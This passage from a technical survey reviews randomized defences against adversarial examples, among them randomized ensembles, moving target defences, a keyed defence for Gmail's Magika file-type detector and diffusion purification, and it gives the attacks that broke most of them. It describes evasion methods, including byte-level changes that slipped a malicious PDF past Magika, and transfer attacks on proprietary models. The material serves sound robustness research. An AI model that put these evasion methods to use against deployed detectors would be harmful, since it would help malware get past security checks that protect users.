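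An attacker using EOT follows the gradient of the average loss. The two classifiers have equal scores, so their gradients have equal weight and the step goes along the diagonal. At the edge of the budget, the attack has moved the input 0.71 along each axis. The table uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), summed over the two classifiers.

| Perturbation (a, b) | Scores | Accuracy of the mixture | Summed loss |
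|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 100% | 0.742 |
| (1, 0) | −0.2 and 0.8 | 50% | 1.169 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 and 0.09 | 100% | 1.296 |

The harmless perturbation has the higher loss. The loss grows smoothly as a score falls and doesn't jump at zero, where the answer changes, so two near misses add up to a higher loss than one clear error. More steps or random restarts don't help, because (0.71, 0.71) has the highest summed loss within the budget. Even if PGD starts at (1, 0), where the first classifier is wrong, small steps lead back to the diagonal because the gradient there is (0.55, 0.31). An evaluator who trusts the end point of this attack would report 100% robust accuracy for a mixture whose robust accuracy is 50%.

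Averaging worked on the two swapped pixels, but here the budget is too small to fool both classifiers, so the attacker should target only one. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) pointed out that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explain the failure another way. They prove that, for linear classifiers, each step of PGD on the average loss is identical to a step against a single auxiliary classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. In the example, this auxiliary classifier is not in the ensemble. Its score is f₁ + f₂ = 1.6 − a − b and its boundary is 1.6/√2 ≈ 1.13 away, so it is robust at a budget of 1.

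### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that goes through the members one at a time, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). For linear classifiers it works as follows:

1. Sort the members from the most to the least probable and start with no perturbation.
2. Find the shortest direction to the next member's decision boundary.
3. Add a push in that direction to the current perturbation, and rescale the result to the full budget. If this member can be fooled at all, the push is strong enough to fool it even after rescaling.
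4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. Otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining members.

In the example, ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools the first classifier. It then computes a push of about 4 for the second classifier, and rescaling gives roughly (0.24, 0.97), which fools the second classifier but no longer the first. Accuracy is 50% at both points, so ARC gives the correct answer.

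To attack deep networks, ARC approximates each network near the current image by a linear function, finds the nearest wrong class, and repeats this for every member of the ensemble in each round. When the perturbation was limited per pixel, ARC worked best with a step size equal to the whole budget. Such large steps may have spoiled the attack on HRS, but ARC can use them because it rejects any step that makes the ensemble more accurate.

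Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it always finds a perturbation within the budget that makes at least one member wrong, whenever such a perturbation exists and all members are right about the clean input. They prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers and that PGD on the average loss is not. Their counterexample has two classifiers with opposite weights, so that the scores are b + w·δ and b − w·δ. If PGD starts where w·δ = 0, the two gradients cancel and it never moves. A random start would almost always avoid this problem. The example with perpendicular axes is more serious because the loss is highest at a harmless point.

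The experiments used pairs of networks trained with BAT. ARC also works on a single network, which allows a fair comparison. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Mixture, PGD | Mixture, ARC | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 45.7% | 42.4% |
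| CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% | 19.5% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks appeared to be 15 points more robust than the adversarially trained network alone. Under ARC, it was five points worse than that network was under PGD, but part of this gap comes from using different attacks. When ARC attacked both, the ensemble was 1.7 points worse on CIFAR-10 and also worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but three points better on SVHN. Dbouk and Shanbhag's conclusion that such ensembles are more vulnerable than a single network is therefore too strong for SVHN, unless ARC missed more effective perturbations there. Still, ARC removed most or all of the apparent gain on every dataset.

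Adding ten random restarts did not make PGD more effective. The CIFAR-10 mixture's accuracy under attack was 63.0% with restarts and 61.1% without them. From the restarts, PGD keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the most members. In tests where the first network answered at least 80% of queries, attacking it alone worked better than attacking the average, consistent with the calculation for BAT.

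The drop in accuracy was even larger for DVERGE, a method that trains several networks to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks and drew one with equal probability. Each network was right on about 87% of the adversarial images made for another, but on none of those made for itself. The mixture had 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. An attack that could fool only one network at a time would leave about 67%. ARC's images fooled more than two and a half of the three networks on average, even though images made for one network rarely fooled another.

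DVERGE also shows that poor transfer between channels is weak evidence that the switching networks are robust. An attack on HRS that averaged exactly over all 900 paths could still produce an image that comes close to fooling many paths but fools few, so a convincing test would also need an attack that counts the paths it has fooled.

### ARC can miss the best attack

A consistent attack finds a perturbation that causes some error, but not necessarily the one that lowers accuracy most. Suppose an ensemble has three members, drawn with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One perturbation fools only the first member, and another fools both the second and third. ARC starts by fooling the first member, which leaves accuracy at 60%. If its next candidate fools only the second member, accuracy would rise to 70%, so ARC rejects that candidate and never reaches the perturbation that would lower accuracy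 to 40%.

When an ensemble has many members, no efficient method is likely to find the best attack every time. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* shows that finding it is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers, once the number of members grows with the dimension of the data. The appendix to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) explains that finding the perturbation that fools the most linear classifiers is the same problem as finding the line or plane that misclassifies the fewest points, which is known to be NP-hard. This hardly matters for two or three linear members, because an evaluator can check every subset of them.

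*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023) proposes that a good attack should be effective and maximal. Broadly, an effective attack fools at least one member whenever that is possible, and a maximal one continues until it can't fool another member without losing one it has already fooled. The paper shows that existing attacks lack at least one of these properties. Robust accuracies measured with ARC are therefore upper limits, which a better attack may lower. The 2025 version of the work, *Lattice Climber Attack*, proposes a new attack of the same name.

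### How much a mixture can gain

After defeating BAT, the same researchers asked when mixing can help at all. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from two given classifiers and sort the inputs into five kinds. The attacker can fool either member but not both at once (a share q of inputs), both at once (r), only the first (s₁), only the second (s₂), or neither. If the members answer with probabilities α₁ and α₂, the mixture's risk, meaning its error rate under the best attack, is

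risk = q · max(α₁, α₂) + r + s₁α₁ + s₂α₂

Only the inputs in q give the defender a reason to mix. Let η₁ = q + r + s₁ and η₂ = q + r + s₂ be the risks of the two members alone. The mixture beats both of them exactly when

q > |η₁ − η₂|

and the best weights are then one half each, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − q). If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better member. In the example with perpendicular axes, q, η₁ and η₂ are all 1, so the risk is one half.

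This explains much of what went wrong with BAT. Its second network was never attacked in training and has a risk of 100%, so the two networks' risks are far apart and the condition is hard to meet. Tuning with PGD had given the first network a weight of about 0.9. But with two classifiers, only zero, one half or one can be the unique optimal weight, so 0.9 appeared optimal because PGD was a weak attack.

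For any number of members, sorted so that η₁ is the smallest risk, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

min over k of ηₖ/k ≤ risk of the mixture ≤ largest ηₖ

The upper limit holds because the mixture can't do worse than its worst member. An ordinary ensemble that averages scores has no such guarantee. By the lower limit, mixing a network of risk 54% with one of risk 100% can't bring the risk below 50%, so the 61.1% accuracy reported for BAT on CIFAR-10 was impossible.

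Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a better training method, BARRE. Its first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole current ensemble, including itself, so it becomes robust on its own, unlike BAT's second network. The method regularly recalculates the best probabilities for drawing each member during training. This search is short for up to three members, since three classifiers have only ten sets of probabilities that might need checking.

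The table gives accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The independent ensembles contain networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Network | Members in each mixture | One adversarially trained network | Independent networks, mixed | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

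Mixing improved robustness by three to five points and also raised clean accuracy slightly. Most of the gain came from drawing among independently trained robust networks, while BARRE's special training added 0.3 to 1.6 points. In the 2022 tests with a Euclidean budget, mixing eight such networks gained less than three points.

These gains are small compared with the theoretical limit. Five networks with a risk of 58% each could in principle form a mixture with a risk of 11.6%, or about 88% robust accuracy. The ResNet-20 mixture reached 47.4% robust accuracy. BARRE reached 44.4% with two members. If the second member was as robust as the first, the formula gives q ≈ 5%, meaning the attacker had to choose between the members on only about one image in twenty. One perturbation fooled both members on most of the images the attacker could fool.

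BARRE's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. An ordinary ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, trained with MRBoost, was practically as robust (52.15%, compared with 52.13% for BARRE), but it needs 4.4 billion operations for each prediction instead of 1.1 billion. Both systems need the same amount of memory because each stores four networks. For a device with little computing power, the lower computation may be a better reason to draw a classifier at random than the uncertainty this creates for an attacker.

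### When one fixed classifier does as well

Some theorems seem to prove that randomness helps and others that it is unnecessary. They differ in who moves first and in which classifiers the defender may use. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) had let the attacker randomise as well as the defender in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) set out to resolve the conflict between the theorems in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*.

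| Theorem | Order of moves | Classifiers allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, 2020 | The defender commits; the attacker replies without randomising and pays for changes | Any two-class classifier based on a continuous score, and finite mixtures | Some mixture beats any given fixed classifier |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2021 | Both may randomise, so the order does not affect the value of the game | Mixtures of classifiers | Approximate equilibria always exist |
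| Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023 | The defender commits to members and probabilities; the attacker replies at no cost | Members of a given list, and mixtures of them | Mixing two members helps exactly when q > \|η₁ − η₂\| |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | The defender commits; the attacker replies at no cost | Members of a given set and their mixtures, then a larger set of fixed classifiers | A mixture can beat every member, but with two classes some fixed classifier does at least as well |

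The last result has a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "cat" for image x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "cat" whenever p(x) is above t. For a given cat image, let m be the lowest value of p that the attacker can reach within the budget. Under attack, the randomised classifier is wrong with probability 1 − m. A fixed classifier is wrong if t is at least m, which is true for a share 1 − m of thresholds. The same argument works for trucks, with the highest value of p instead of the lowest. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the same risk as the randomised one, so at least one of them has equal or lower risk.

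This does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker incurs a penalty for every change. For the same penalty λ, an attacker who is certain to cause an error in a fixed classifier may have only a 10% chance of causing one in a mixture. Without the penalty, the mixture loses this advantage.

It also doesn't contradict the example with perpendicular axes, where a mixture had 50% accuracy and each member had 0%, because the defender there could use only the two members. If the defender may combine them, the fixed classifier with score f₁ + f₂ classifies that input correctly under any attack within the budget, but it has to run both members for every query.

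The threshold argument works only for two classes. With three, a randomised classifier can beat every fixed one. In one example, three inputs from different classes are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.8, and the attacker can move each input a distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A fixed classifier gives only one answer at each common point, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, for a robust accuracy of at most 33%.

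Two classifiers can resolve the three conflicts in opposite ways. One picks the first class over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, and the other reverses all three choices. Each alone has 0% robust accuracy, because every input loses one of its conflicts. An equal mixture has 50%, because at least one classifier is right at any point the attacker can reach. With only two classes, two of the three inputs would share a label and not conflict.

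Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such conflicts in data made up of separate points. They conclude that randomisation can be crucial when there are more than two classes. Meunier and colleagues show that if inputs from two classes are always more than twice the budget apart, some fixed classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Conflicts are probably rare among photographs, because at a budget of 8/255 they require two images of different classes that differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value. For image classifiers, the case for mixing therefore rests mainly on the imperfections of the networks people can train.

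### Fixing the random draws in advance

A defender can also turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one by drawing the random values once, storing them, and letting the resulting classifiers vote on every input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves when this preserves robustness. The attacker moves after the draws and may know all of them. Suppose that, for a given image, the randomised classifier errs with probability at most ½ − η under every allowed perturbation. A vote is then very likely to be right for any one perturbation. To be right for all of them at once, it needs about

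t = (100/η²) · log( N/δ )

stored draws, where N is the number of perturbations available to the attacker and δ is a small allowed chance of failure.

The logarithm limits t, but t can still be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows 17 whole-number changes to each, so N is 17 to the power of 3,072. With η = 0.1, the formula requires about 87 million draws. The guarantee can also be loose. A randomised classifier with an average risk of 20% could err 40% of the time on half the images and never on the others. With η = 0.1, the theorem would then guarantee only that the risk is at most about 50%, because the first half of the images do not meet its condition.

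The vote over stored random filters described earlier used 11 draws, with a network trained for each, a case the theorem does not cover. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.0% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original randomised defence. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were 67.0% and 65.9%. These numbers are doubtful for both versions, because AutoAttack is usually stronger than 20-step PGD but reduced accuracy less here.

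Adding noise to the input allows a simpler guarantee if the defender always returns the most likely label. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) shows that an allowed perturbation cannot change the label if the label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2τ, where τ is the most that any allowed perturbation can change the probability of any outcome. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and perturbations of Euclidean length up to σ/2, τ is about 0.20, so a lead of 40 percentage points is enough. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee does not apply to a label from a single random draw.

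## Changing or rotating the deployed model

Some defences keep a pool of whole neural networks, choose among them for each query, and may replace the whole pool after a while. Their designers often call this moving target defence, a term from network security, where defenders keep changing details such as port numbers so that an attacker's information goes out of date.

A defence that switches between networks can keep secret either the random choice of network or the networks themselves. In the first case, the attacker has the weights of every network in the pool and looks for a perturbation that fools as much of the pool as possible, as with the randomised ensembles of Dbouk and Shanbhag. In the second, the attacker has to make the perturbation on substitute networks and hope that it transfers to the real ones.

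An attacker who has every weight still cannot know which network a fresh random draw will select, but hiding a network gives no protection once someone has copied it. Both defences depend on perturbations transferring poorly between networks. Switching gains little if a perturbation made on the attacker's networks also fools most of the networks the defender might use.

### A known pool: MTDeep

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) answer each query with one network drawn at random from a pool. For MNIST, they trained a convolutional network, a plain multi-layer network and a recurrent network. For ImageNet, they used six well-known published networks.

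The probabilities come from a game in which the defender moves first. The attacker knows the networks, can learn the probabilities by watching the system, and picks the most effective attack from a list. The defender sets α, the assumed share of queries that come from attackers. At α = 0 the system always uses the most accurate network, and at α = 1 the probabilities depend only on how the networks perform under attack.

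The table gives the fooling rates on MNIST for single-step FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the defender's best strategy at α = 1.

| Network that answers | Attack made on convolutional | Attack made on plain | Attack made on recurrent | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% | 27.4% |
| Plain | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% | 6.1% |
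| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% | 66.5% |

With these probabilities, each of the three attacks succeeds about 71% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Choosing the networks with equal probability would let the attack on the plain network succeed about 76% of the time. The ImageNet attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a given network when added to almost any image. Against them, the mixture kept 42% accuracy, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

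Sengupta and colleagues also defined a measure of how much a pool can gain from switching, which they call differential immunity. Let e be the percentage of images on which attack u fools network n. Then

δ = min over u of (max over n of e − min over n of e + 1) / (max over n of e + 1)

A value of 1 means that every attack leaves at least one network completely unaffected. The MNIST pool scored 0.29 and the ImageNet pool 0.34, and Sengupta and colleagues identify these low scores as the factor limiting their defence. The measure is lenient, because an attack that fools five of six networks does not lower it if the sixth is immune.

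The main weakness is that every listed attack targets a single network, although the attacker knows all the networks and could average their gradients. The off-diagonal entries in the table are already between 25% and 76% for perturbations that nobody designed to transfer. The game guarantees the best result only against the listed attacks, so 42% is an upper limit that a joint attack would probably lower.

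Choosing a network at random can also be worse than using one network alone. After Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the three MNIST networks, choosing among them with equal probability misclassified about 24% of attacked images, while the convolutional network alone misclassified 20%. The strongest attack in that test was run on only 20 images, but the result fits the theory of mixtures, in which adding a weak model can make the mixture worse.

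### Mixing different defences

Rathbun and colleagues filled the pool with different kinds of defence and added attacks on two members at once. They call the method Game Theoretic Mixed Experts (GaME). The defender measures the accuracy r(d, a) of each defence d under each attack a, and then finds the probabilities λ that give the best result against the worst attack:

max over λ of min over a of Σ λ(d) · r(d, a)

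This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. Most of the work lies in running the attacks.

On CIFAR-10 the pool had seven members: BaRT with one and with five random transformations, two adversarially trained networks, two spiking networks (whose units communicate in pulses), and a defence called Trash is Treasure, which alters the image by attacking one network and then classifies it with another. The solution used an adversarially trained network for 36.5% of queries and a spiking network for 27%, although the spiking network had 0% accuracy under the attack aimed at it. The spiking network is useful because attacks transfer poorly between it and the other members, in either direction.

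Some members are themselves random, so Rathbun and colleagues needed an attack that handles randomness. Their Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME) combines EOT with momentum, like the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues. MIME uses 10 draws per step and a momentum constant of 0.5. It produced the BaRT results already mentioned, which are shown below with the clean accuracy.

| Transformations in BaRT | Clean | Under MIME |
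|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

Two attacks that did not average over draws left 59.5% and 70.8% accuracy with ten transformations, so averaging helped. But MIME took only 10 steps, and another run in the same comparison left 23.2%, so 43.5% is not the lowest accuracy an attacker can reach.

Rathbun and colleagues ran 28 attacks for the mixture, one on each of the seven members and one on each of the 21 pairs. The best single defence had 45% accuracy under the worst attack on it. Drawing one defence per query gave 56.4% with the computed probabilities and 51.6% with equal probabilities. The headline figure of 63% comes from a version that draws up to four defences and averages their predictions, so some of the gain comes from the averaging and not from the draw.

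These numbers probably overstate the protection, for two reasons. First, results from attacks on pairs are weak evidence about a perturbation designed for all seven members. Rathbun and colleagues report that their joint attack scales poorly beyond two members, and it left 54.6% accuracy against a vote of three undefended networks, which suggests the attack is weak. Second, the game scores each attack by its average over all the images, but a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image. If one attack fooled the mixture on the first half of the images and another on the second half, each would leave 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picked the right one for each image would leave 0%.

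### Networks the attacker has not seen

Anyone who buys a device can extract its neural network and prepare attacks at leisure. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes a defence against this for vision systems that might encounter doctored road signs. Each system makes its own variants of a base network, retrains them, and combines their outputs by vote. It replaces the variants when it is idle.

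Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, developed the idea for online services. Their defence also starts from one accurate base network and makes a pool of ten:

1. Copy the base network ten times and add random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Retrain each copy on its own version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones, until it is nearly as accurate as the base.
3. Adversarially train some of the copies, five for MNIST and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.
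4. For each query, run all ten and return the answer of the most confident one.
5. After a fixed number of queries, 1,000 in the experiments, replace the whole pool with a new one.

Making the pool involves randomness, but the choice of network within it is deterministic, so anyone who obtained the current pool could attack it like an ordinary ensemble. The rule in step 4 makes this easier, because the attacker needs only one of the ten networks to be wrong with very high confidence.

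The sequel, *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), tries to fix that rule by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. It sends images beyond a threshold to the adversarially trained copies and the rest to the other copies. The table compares both versions on CIFAR-10, with nine adversarially trained copies and the stricter of two thresholds. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs.

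| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

Both papers call the first three attacks white-box, but the attacker had only the weights of the base network, which is not in the pool. The results for Morphence therefore measure how well attacks transfer from the base network to its copies. This explains the large gain against Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations are barely large enough to fool the base network and so transfer badly. PGD changes images by more than this minimum, and against it the first version of Morphence did no better than the undefended network. Amich and colleagues found that almost all the PGD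 images had gone to copies without adversarial training, because those copies were the most confident.

The new routing raises accuracy under PGD to 52%, but none of these tests included an attack on the router. An attacker who knew about it could try to change the classifier's answer while keeping the image's features close to the training data. Another reason to doubt the result is that the perturbation budget was 0.3 for both datasets, nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. When a classifier keeps half its accuracy under changes that large, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than robustness.

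### What renewing the pool adds

Renewing the pool of models is meant to make old adversarial examples useless. To test this, Amich and Eshete ran SPSA against the first pool and tried the successful images on the four later pools. About 13% of them still worked on MNIST and about 79% on CIFAR-10. All the pools descend from the same base network, and on CIFAR-10, the harder task, the noise and retraining did not make the pools different enough to stop the images from transferring.

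Training each copy on its own transformed images, to make the copies differ, lowered the share of FGSM examples that transferred between copies on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 86%, and the share of SPSA examples from 84% to 78%. Adding more noise to the weights generally reduced transfer further, but too much noise ruins a copy's accuracy beyond repair.

Renewing the pools also takes computing power. A service can't use up pools faster than it trains them. If a pool takes an hour to train and the service handles 100 queries a second, each pool has to last for 360,000 queries on average. The experiments avoided this limit by preparing five pools in advance for 5,000 queries.

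*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested several recent defences of this type on Android and Windows malware. Both transfer attacks and query attacks evaded detection at high rates. The paper also showed that an attacker can discover important settings of the defence and information about how it produces its predictions.

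### A malware detector in production

The better an attacker can imitate a hidden network, the less hiding it helps. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured this on Magika, a network Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file so that it can send the file to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Magika is open source, and Gmail was running the published weights, so outsiders had white-box access to a production model.

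Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. The attack uses gradients to find promising bytes, tries replacements, keeps the best and repeats. With the real weights, it succeeded in about 90% of cases by changing 10 bytes. When the file had to remain valid and keep working, the attack had to change 13 bytes for the same success rate. Nasr and colleagues used this attack to send a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, after removing its file extension.

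One defence is to retrain Magika and keep the new weights private. An attacker can still train a substitute model on similar data, from a different random start, and look for changes that fool it. With 10 bytes changed, this attack succeeded only 35% of the time. But training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them brought the success rate close to the white-box level.

This attack is a form of EOT. The defender's hidden network is one random draw from all the networks that the training process could produce, and each substitute is another such draw. The only difference from EOT over random crops is that each draw requires training a network. Keeping the weights secret therefore increases the computation the attack needs, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can train enough substitutes.

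Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that transfer improves steadily with the number of substitute models, including against defended models, and reported success rates above 90% on proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

Nasr and colleagues tried other ways of making the private network different:

- Reading bytes from secret positions in the file helped at first, but attacks made on up to 4,096 substitutes with random positions succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could also narrow down the positions by sending test files, and then needed fewer substitutes.
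- Fine-tuning the public network so that its gradients pointed away from the private one's, an idea similar to DRIFT's, worked against a single substitute. It failed once the attacker trained more substitutes with the same penalty.
- Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% for 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered soon succeeded almost every time.

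### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The paper's own proposal makes the possible private networks differ far more from one another. Before classification, the system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and passes each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. The private network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

A round of AES replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups and combines them with the key. Changing one byte of the file therefore changes several bytes of the network's input, in a way that depends on the key. A substitute trained with a different key responds to different changes, so an attacker can learn little about the real network from the substitute's gradients. The ten or more rounds of full AES would make similar files look unrelated and leave the network little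 to learn from. Even a few rounds reduce accuracy markedly, but one round preserves most of it and adds less than a microsecond per file.

In the main test, the attacker knew the whole method except the key and the private weights. The attacker trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of those successes were ordinary classification errors. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

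The key is the same for every query, so the defence relies on a hidden model rather than on random draws. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle, except that the key is harder to replace than an ordinary cryptographic key, because the network was trained on bytes scrambled with it and would need retraining.

Nasr and colleagues claim only that the public version of Magika no longer helps an attacker. Someone who obtained the key and the weights could still attack the network directly, and changing very many bytes, even at random, can also cause errors. The key also does not stop an attacker who sends files to the real system and learns from its answers. In the paper's tests, attacking the target directly worked better than transferring attacks from substitute models.

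## Newer defences built on random noise: diffusion purification and multi-resolution voting

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to rebuild a clean image from the attacked one before classifying it. It uses a generative model, a network trained to generate ordinary images. The best-known versions add a lot of random noise in the process, so the attacker has to account for a random computation hundreds of steps long.

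### Purification with an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, trained an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low values to ordinary images and high values to unusual ones. Their defence then moves the input downhill in small, noisy steps:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(Xₖ) + τ · Zₖ

Zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise, and the step size τ is 0.01. A long enough run erases both the perturbation and the content of the starting image, so the defender has to stop before the content is lost. Up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and Hill and colleagues settled on 1,500. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.3% to 84.1%.

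Under an attack with BPDA and EOT, the defence kept 54.9% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But BPDA treated all 1,500 steps as if they left the image unchanged, so 54.9% is an upper limit. An attack with a more accurate gradient might lower it a lot.

That happened to a similar purifier from 2021, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which adds noise once and then takes only a few steps. Its developers reported 70.0% accuracy against BPDA with EOT. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) pointed out that BPDA is unnecessary here because the defence consists of ordinary passes through networks. An attack using the defence's own gradients later reduced accuracy to 33.5%.

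### DiffPure

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images at every level, from a light grain to pure static. Image generators start it from static. In DiffPure, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start it from the input:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (static). For CIFAR-10 the main choice is 0.1.
2. Mix the input x with Gaussian noise ε: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where α shrinks as t* grows.
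3. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41/255 per pixel value, five times the perturbation budget. This is meant to hide the perturbation but leave the larger shapes visible. More noise would remove more of the perturbation, but it would also erase what the classifier needs.

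Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but their theorem does not quantify the effect. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. At t* = 0.1, that is about ten times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction, so the noisy copies of a clean image and of its attacked version hardly overlap. Randomised smoothing could not guarantee robustness at this distance either. The robustness therefore has to come from how the diffusion model and the classifier handle the noisy image, which only an attack can test.

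In its first tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack, with each gradient averaged over 20 random draws. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had 65.24% under attack. Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure needed no examples of the attack it would face.

In the same paper, Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from step 3. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness makes the defence stronger. In hindsight, the drop could also mean that the randomness had mainly been disrupting the attack used in the test.

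### Getting a gradient through the whole chain

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal signals at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. For DiffPure, this quickly exceeds what a graphics card can hold. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

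Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This shortened chain fitted into memory, so they could backpropagate through it. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in their tests.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
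|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Purifier treated as the identity | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened chain | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened chain | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient lowered the defence's accuracy under attack by 27 points. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier that repeatedly compares the image with the original input as it removes the noise, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Lee and Kim recommended testing these defences using PGD with EOT rather than AutoAttack, and computing gradients through the full process wherever memory allows.

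BPDA does so badly here because it assumes that the defence behaves roughly like the identity function, and diffusion purifiers do not. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers noticeably restructure even clean images. The maps also suggest that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths or redirects the perturbation.

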